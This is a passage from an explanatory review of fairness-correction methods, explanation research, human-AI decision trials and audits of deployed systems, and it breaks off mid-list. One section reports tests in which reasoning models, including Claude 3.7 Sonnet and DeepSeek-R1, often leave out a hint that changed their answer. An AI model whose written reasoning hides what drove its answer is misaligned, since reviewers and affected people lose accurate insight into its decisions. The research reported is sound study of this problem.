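Suppose the model flags group A too often, and the penalty weight on the gap in selection rates has reached 0.1. One more flag in group A widens the gap by 1/100, while one more mistake raises the overall error rate by 1/200. Each additional flag in group A therefore counts as much as 0.2 mistakes, and each additional flag in group B offsets 0.2 mistakes.

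| | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| **Group B** | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from the data. This algorithm keeps changing its weights in response to the model's decisions, so it controls the gap in those decisions and not just in the records.

The result is a collection of models, and the agency picks one at random for each decision. This gives a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a single model could, but two identical applicants may get different answers. The agency does not need to know an applicant's group when it decides.

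The exponentiated gradient method can enforce equal selection rates or equal error rates but not calibration, because each new model changes which people share a score. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) notes that the original method handles only yes-or-no predictions and typically one fairness criterion at a time.

### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. One threshold per group is enough to equalise true positive rates, but equalising false positive rates as well usually requires some randomness. Within a group, the agency might flag everyone above an upper threshold, nobody below a lower one, and a random share of the people in between.

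The earlier rule with equal precision shows what this can involve. Its true positive rate was 0.80 in both groups, but its false positive rate was 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B. To equalise these rates using only the existing flags, the agency can keep each flag in group B with a probability of 0.96 and flag each unflagged person there with a probability of 0.16:

true positive rate in group B = 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.80

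false positive rate in group B = 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.20

The error rates now match only because the agency investigates about 13 randomly chosen people in group B whom the model had cleared. No other adjustment of these flags equalises the error rates with fewer total mistakes, counting both kinds of mistake equally.

Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the group that the model predicts worst limits performance for everyone, which gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data about that group. The argument is persuasive for a bank, which loses money on bad predictions, but less so for a welfare investigation, where much of the harm falls on the people investigated.

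They also prove that if the original scores are close to the best possible predictions, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible among all rules with equal error rates. In that case, a complicated training procedure would improve little on the adjustment. The main practical drawback is that the agency must know each person's group when it decides.

### Which correction gives the best trade-off?

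Hundreds of later papers reported improvements on threshold adjustment. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested such claims on tabular data, records with columns such as age and income. Five of its six datasets came from the 2018 American Community Survey and were used for tasks such as predicting income or health insurance. The sixth was a survey of medical care.

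They combined four standard types of model with five correction methods, including that of Agarwal and colleagues. Counting the uncorrected models, this gave 20 combinations. They trained each one with 50 random settings on each of 11 tasks, for a total of about 11,000 models. They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds, allowing a range of gaps in error rates. At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical uncertainty.

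Earlier comparisons were misleading partly because researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal, while the competing methods left some gap. A method that leaves a five-point gap can easily look more accurate than one that leaves none. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of threshold adjustment that stops at any chosen gap.

The other flaw was that competing methods often started from different models. If a new method uses a better predictor than the one whose thresholds the researchers adjusted, its advantage may come from the predictor rather than from how it corrects bias. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocess" a corrected model by choosing the thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, whatever the gap between groups. This shows how good its underlying scores are. Adjusting the thresholds on those same scores then allows the methods to be compared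 on equal terms.

Correction during training can still improve prediction. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a correction method. This may be because such methods use more computing time; the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing, and they compared methods only on equal error rates. But for an agency that wants equal error rates and knows people's groups, the evidence strongly favours starting with the most accurate model and adjusting its thresholds.

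The size of the gap also depends on which groups the agency compares. The most accurate model of income had a gap in error rates of 38 percentage points across four racial groups, but 16 points when the researchers used only data on white and Black people.

### Who pays for a smaller gap

A gap can shrink because the worse-off group gains, the better-off group loses, or both. *Levelling down* means closing the gap by making some people worse off without helping anyone.

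In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 13 bias-correction methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, with tasks such as recognising malignant skin lesions. They tuned the settings separately for each method and dataset, and the experiments took more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The well-tuned ordinary model did about as well as the specialised methods, and no specialised method was best on every dataset. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model during training, affected both accuracy and fairness. A study that tunes its new method more carefully than the ordinary model can therefore report a fairness gain that came from the tuning.

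Levelling down is clear in one of their skin lesion datasets. The figures below are the percentage chance that the model scores a random malignant case higher than a random benign one. The GapReg method penalises differences between groups during training.

| | Worse-served age group | Better-served age group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| **GapReg** | 82.6 | 85.6 | 3.1 |

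The gap fell by a quarter, but predictions became worse for both age groups.

Across 90 combinations of method and dataset, both groups did better than under ordinary training in 29 and worse in 39. Not all of the 39 are levelling down, since the gap between them did not always shrink. Tan and colleagues had also chosen a strong baseline, an ordinary model that already served both groups well.

The most reliable method was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It makes random changes to the training images so that the model learns from more varied examples. It raised overall accuracy on all seven datasets, and both groups did at least as well as before. However, the accuracy gap between the groups widened on five of the seven, in most cases by less than one percentage point. On the skin lesion data, a regulator who looked only at the gap would prefer GapReg, although RandAugment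 was more accurate for both age groups.

On tabular data, by contrast, gains for the disadvantaged group mostly came with losses for the advantaged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 44 tasks, such as predicting income and creditworthiness, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, gave 256 combinations of method and task. The number of favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64 percent of these combinations and fell in 3 percent. For the advantaged group, it fell in 52 percent and rose in 7 percent.

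Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of images and text, which found levelling down. They suggest that image models fit the fairness constraint almost perfectly on the training data and then fail to generalise, while models of tabular data behave much the same on new records as on the training data. Part of the contrast may also arise because Tan and colleagues measure accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues count favourable decisions as benefits, even when they are mistakes. For example, approving a loan for someone who cannot repay it lowers accuracy but still counts as a benefit.

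They also tried applying the strongest method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing, although the gap stayed wider than when they applied the method to everyone. Favourable decisions rose by 3.3 percentage points overall, compared with 2.3 points when the method was applied to everyone. This could work for a lender that can afford to make more loans, but a college with a fixed number of places cannot admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another.

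### Bias tests for language models

Large language models can also make predictions about people whose records are included in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared this approach with traditional models on income, reoffending and credit data, using eight correction methods of each kind. The language-model methods put 16 example records in the prompt and tried to reduce bias by choosing or altering those examples.

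The traditional methods were on average 11 percent more accurate than those using GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, and their gaps between groups were 48 to 60 percent smaller. Li and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and three other newer models on two income tasks, and traditional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Training a language model on the full dataset helped, but did not make the results significantly fairer than those of traditional methods.

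The examples in the prompt had a large effect. These are results for GPT-4o-mini on the COMPAS data, where the favourable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap by race in favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 61 points |
| 16 chosen at random | 63% | 39 points |
| 16 balanced by race and outcome | 61% | 55 points |
| 16 chosen by a search for fairness and accuracy | 60% | 11 points |

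Balancing the examples by sex and outcome cut the gap between men and women from 24 points to less than 2. The same method left a 55-point gap by race, so success on one attribute is weak evidence of success on another.

Li and colleagues also explain why earlier studies of language models looked more encouraging. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues instead used the natural mix of groups and outcomes in the income data, the gap in favourable predictions rose by 138 percent. The running example shows one way this can happen. The rule with equal error rates flags 50 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. If half the people in each group had the outcome, the same rule would flag 50 percent of both, and the gap would disappear.

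Other tests measure stereotypes instead of decisions. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, used five of them:

| Test | What it measures | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet | How often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative | 50% |
| BBQ | Whether answers to ambiguous questions lean towards stereotypes | 0 |
| WinoBias, WinoGender | Whether the model links pronouns to people according to gender stereotypes | 0 |

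A BBQ-style question might ask whether an old man or a young man forgot a password, when the text gives no clue. An unbiased score can be misleading. On CrowS-Pairs, that score is 50 percent, which a model would also get by choosing sentences at random. A model that always preferred stereotypes about one group and always rejected them about another would get 50 percent too, if the test had equal numbers of both.

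Raj and colleagues tested two Llama models and the newer Qwen3.5-27B, all with openly available weights. Their most effective method had the model revise its first answer in steps that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people, such as noticing a stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it. In the best case, the average distance from an unbiased score was 2 percent, and accuracy on reasoning tests was 90 percent. Revision reduced bias more than additional training did, and adding a worked example to the prompt did not consistently help.

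A bias score therefore describes a model together with its prompt and procedure, and a company that reports one should publish all three. These results do not cover the leading commercial models of late 2026. None of the five tests involves a loan or a benefit claim, so an agency could not learn from even a perfect score how the model would treat its applicants.

### What stored datasets leave out

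Some popular datasets aren't good enough to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. German Credit has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975, and Cruz and Hardt report that errors in its coding make it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. They excluded it, and also COMPAS because of problems with how its data were collected. Half of the single-attribute tasks in Chen and colleagues' study use one of these two datasets, and some compare men and women in German Credit.

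Other benchmarks may be too easy. Waterbirds, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains pictures of birds against land or water, and no people. Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but had much more difficulty with datasets about people.

Unreliable labels are a deeper problem, because they distort measurements of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. Suppose 35 people in each group of 100 really have the outcome, but biased officials wrongly recorded it for 15 more people in group A and failed to record it for 15 in group B. The records then show the familiar 50 in group A and 20 in group B. A model that predicted the true outcomes perfectly would disagree with 30 of the 200 labels and appear to be 85 percent accurate, while one that reproduced the officials' bias would score 100 percent. Kamiran and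 Calders tested their methods against unaltered labels, as is standard, so some of the accuracy that a correction appears to lose may be agreement with past discrimination.

Even with accurate labels, a test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores can miss differences that matter for fairness. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scenarios in which all three have exactly the same statistical distribution. In one, the most accurate score uses a person's group, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but any such test must give both the same result.

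Most of these experiments also train and test on different parts of the same dataset, so the population stays the same, whereas an agency's applicants may change. Suppose the model's false positive rate in group B rises from 0.05 to 0.15 after the agency has set the random correction described earlier. With the correction, group B's rate is now 0.15 × 0.96 + 0.85 × 0.16 = 0.28, compared with 0.20 in group A. Without it, group B's rate would be 0.15, still lower than group A's. The agency would discover this only by counting its errors again while the system was in use.

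## Experiments on explanations and the people who use them

Stored datasets don't include the official who reads a model's output or the applicant affected by the decision. An explanation might help the official understand the model, trust it or decide better, and help the applicant contest the result. Studies often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. An explanation also has to describe the model correctly, which researchers can test without users.

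### Testing explanations against the model

A saliency map explains an image model's prediction by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test whether these maps depend on the model. In one, they replaced the numbers a trained network had learned with random ones, layer by layer, redrawing the map each time. In the other, they trained a new network to memorise training images with shuffled labels. Neither network can recognise anything in a new picture, so maps that depend on the model should look very different from the originals.

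Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After randomisation, its map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it, but its map of a bird still looked like a bird, so an analyst checking by eye could easily have accepted it.

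The results of these checks depend partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that an ordinary gradient method and Guided Backpropagation both passed. The paper still accepts that a map is useless for finding a model's faults if it doesn't depend on the model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still be wrong.

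Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the seven inputs in opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images.

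Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, and two conflicting explanations may each be correct about what they measure. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Both show how fast the output changes near the case. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, and both estimate how much an input contributed.

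Users rarely know which question an explanation answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to a separate group of about 25 academics and practitioners. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

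An explanation can also look harmless while the model discriminates, so it is no substitute for comparing outcomes by group.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks like an explanation. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

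In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it 54 percent of the time.

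Which text people see also matters. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 88 percent of the models' reasoning but in only 29 percent of their final answers, so an applicant who received only the final answer would usually not learn about it.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones, so a single figure for a model can conceal large variation. The tests also detect only influences that researchers planted, and they do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

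A model's written reasoning can help a reviewer catch problems even if it is sometimes unfaithful. An admission in the text is informative, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem. An agency that used a language model to assess applications could run the same kind of test on its own files. It would change only the applicant's nationality, then check whether the recommendation changed and, if so, whether the reasoning included nationality as a reason.

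### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most recent meta-analysis suggests that explanations add very little to an AI's prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who saw a prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who saw only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If performance follows a bell curve, about 54 percent of people with an explanation do better than the average person who saw only the prediction, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

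Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with a low risk of bias the gain was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a tougher comparison. Across 106 experiments, it compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although it did better than the person alone by 0.64. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more, as these accuracy figures from one set of experiments show.

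| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation is least likely to help people who are bad at the task.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. They did better by 0.30 when people got both, though the range of uncertainty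 around that estimate includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so something else about those 10 papers may account for the difference.

The idea is still plausible, because people cannot learn when to distrust an explanation if they never find out that it misled them. Welfare investigators have little chance to learn this, because they find out nothing about the applications that nobody investigates.

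### How explanations lead people to accept mistakes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than people, so participants could have done best by copying it.

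On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the AI also used LIME to highlight the words behind its answer, they reached 88 percent. Explanations written by one of the researchers did not significantly help either.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those and lower it by 10 points on the other 16. People then gain about 1.7 correct answers and lose 1.6, so their overall accuracy barely changes even though the explanations changed some of their decisions. The book reviews were an exception, probably because people could easily spot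 most of the AI's mistakes there.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which explanations written by language models made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate, and the persuasive ones made people slower.

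In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model is safer when people can read it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, and the model used either two inputs or eight.

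People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output. They were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The last apartment was chosen to produce a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

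The researchers suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information, so in the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula had also corrected the model better in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated the prices before learning anything about the model.

This weakens one of Rudin's practical arguments for interpretable models, that a judge who can read a model will see what it leaves out. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a trained judge might do better. But an agency should not assume that its staff will notice a missing factor just because they can see the formula.

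Making people think before they accept advice seems more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, meaning designs that push people to reason about a case for themselves. These designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing explanations alone, but people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought. A later loan-approval experiment with 288 people, described in CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), found no significant difference in accuracy between people who enjoy such thought more and those who enjoy it less. It did not test cognitive forcing, so the two results are compatible.

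An explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies and found that all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive text, but added almost no information to what people could already tell when they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Someone reading a beer review, for example, can already see that "delicious" is positive, so highlighting the word doesn't help.

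### Feeling informed

People often like explanations that don't make them more accurate. In the beer experiment, 70 percent of people who got the researcher-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula said they were more confident in the model than people who saw eight inputs and no formula, but they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely.

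In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had language models write plain descriptions of charts that explain a model's predictions. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Both ratings are self-reported. Testing understanding would require asking people to predict the model's output, as the apartment experiments did. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

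*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians, whose results appear more positive. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that assessed it, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions reported better diagnoses. But these counts don't show how large or reliable the effects were. Some of the comparisons also don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's predictions. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with an AI that included explanations, but the predictions alone might have produced most of that gain.

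### What people do with risk scores

A risk score can meet a fairness criterion and still lead to unfair decisions if people respond to it unevenly. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied this with online participants who predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial. According to a review, *Man and machine* (2026), participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, and fewer false positives for both Black and white defendants. They were still less accurate than the algorithm. Among high-risk defendants, the score's effect on predictions differed by race.

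Risk scores may also change what people care about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so more accurate predictions can lead to worse decisions if officials start to neglect those goals. In their experiments on bail and lending, participants who saw scores became more averse to risk, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

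#### A trial in Wisconsin

Researchers have also run randomised trials with real judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on age and eight facts about criminal history. The scores lead to a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail.

If the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it, but randomly assigning which cases come with a score still makes it possible to compare the judge's mistakes with and without scores. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without scores, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who don't. With scores, the judge releases 595 and 145, so 5 fewer of the people released go on to offend. But both groups should contain about the same number of people who would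 stay out of trouble if released, so the judge must have made 5 more of them pay bail. The total number of mistakes is the same. This reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to interim data on about 1,900 cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes either way. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail needlessly on more people. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial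 differences. There were signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

#### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Its figures imply the following results.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
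| Share of all defendants released without cash bail | 18% | 24% |
| Share released when the assessment recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Share arrested again within two years | 16% | 17% |

In Utah, the scores did change decisions, and judges released more people. The difference in new arrests was small enough to be due to chance, although the data cannot rule out a rise of a couple of percentage points. The assessment was more lenient than the judges in Utah but harsher than the judge in Dane County, so the same tool may push decisions in opposite directions in the two places.

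Imai and colleagues question whether predicting risk is the right goal. A risk score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone, but the judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. Suppose one defendant has a 40 percent chance of arrest with or without bail, and another has a 25 percent chance without bail and 10 percent with it. The risk score ranks the first defendant higher, but bail would lower the chance of arrest only for the second. Their proposed "triage score" would account for the likely outcomes with and without bail, and for the harm bail does. They have not yet built one for courts to use, and it is difficult to estimate what would have happened under the other decision.

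### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of an explanation well, but their participants, tasks and incentives differ from those in a public office. Participants in the beer experiment took about 17 seconds per review, learned straight away whether they had been right, and saw only reviews with a clear answer. A welfare investigator may spend weeks on a file, and people can still disagree afterwards about whether it merited investigation.

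People can also do worse than an algorithm in one setting and better in another. Green and Chen's online participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm, while the judge in Dane County made better decisions than following the assessment alone would have produced. A judge may know relevant facts that the score omits, whereas online participants usually see only a short description. Since combinations of people and AI do better when the person is better at the task than the AI, laboratory results could be too pessimistic about experienced officials. They could also be too optimistic about overworked officials, who get no bonus for spotting the AI's mistakes.

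Officials also change how they use a tool over time, which a 15-minute experiment cannot detect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on risk scores in Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences. Judges made exceptions for young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk, and gradually used the scores less. The tool's designers had expected public safety to improve, but it did not.

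Even the court trials do not isolate the effect of explanations. The Utah judges who saw a score also saw the nine facts behind it, so the trial compared having both a score and its explanation with having neither. In several laboratory tasks, explanations made wrong advice more convincing. An agency would be wise to expect the same effect among its own staff, though its size there is unknown. The agency could measure it by giving explanations with a random half of its flagged cases, then comparing how often staff overrule the model, and how often they are right to, with and without explanations.

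The experiments on explanations gave them to the people using the AI, and none tested whether someone affected by a decision could get it changed. In the trials, defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a score, and in Utah the judge decided from written files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could recruit people to play applicants, put mistakes in some of their records, and give half of them an explanation of the decision. They could then count how many people in each half found the mistake and persuaded an official to correct it.

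## Audits of systems in use

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah needed the courts' consent, which most researchers cannot get. An audit is usually easier to arrange, because it checks a system already in use. Auditors can send test cases to the system, analyse records of past decisions, or inspect the code and data.

| Design | Access needed | What it can prove | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
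| **Test cases** | A way to submit inputs, sometimes just a customer's account | That changing one detail changes the output | How often such cases arise, and what staff do with the output |
| **Decision records** | The deployer's files, including people's groups | How each group fared in practice | Why the groups fared differently |
| **Code and data** | Cooperation from the vendor or deployer | How the system produces its results, and which label it predicts | How staff use those results |

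An audit can submit the same CV to a hiring tool under two names. If the tool accepts one and rejects the other, the name caused the difference. Other audits analyse records of decisions about real people, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Inspecting the system itself is the hardest to arrange, but it can reveal causes that auditors could only suspect from the other two methods.

### Face analysis by sex and skin type

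In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ all sold software that guessed whether a photo showed a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that the three products misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the software with only a developer's access, but they needed new photos. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a set of test images released by the US government, so an error rate of 34.7 percent for these women would have added only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of this set,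 so the same error rate would add 7.4 points.

The companies received the results about seven weeks before the public did, and all three released new versions. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added two companies. The table gives the difference in error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
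| **Face++** | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| **IBM** | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| **Kairos (not in the first audit)** | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| **Amazon (not in the first audit)** | Unknown | 31.4 points |

Publicly naming the companies probably helped, though nobody had tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so their products may have improved too. IBM's own retest found an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers measured 17 percent. IBM counted only guesses its software made with at least 99 percent confidence.

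A company may also fix only what an audit measures. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's disparities were smallest in guessing gender, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

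### A health programme that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives seriously ill people extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. That hospital automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and asks doctors to consider those above the 55th. Unlike most outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records.

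At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the next year's medical costs, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. An auditor who had only the scores and the costs would have found the scores well calibrated within each group and might have passed the algorithm.

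To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model rated highest-risk.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Cost of emergencies and hospital stays** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
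| **Active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients above the original algorithm's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the prediction, so a real model could not be expected to match it.

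Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The manufacturer had not yet released that change when the paper appeared, so the improvement was in predictions and had not yet affected patients' care.

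Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biased labels can be fixed without new statistical techniques. The technical fix also required knowing how illness leads to medical bills, and deciding that the programme was for people who were ill, not just those whose care was expensive.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with search software from a company called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 of its records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times. The process has seven stages:

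1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of profiles.
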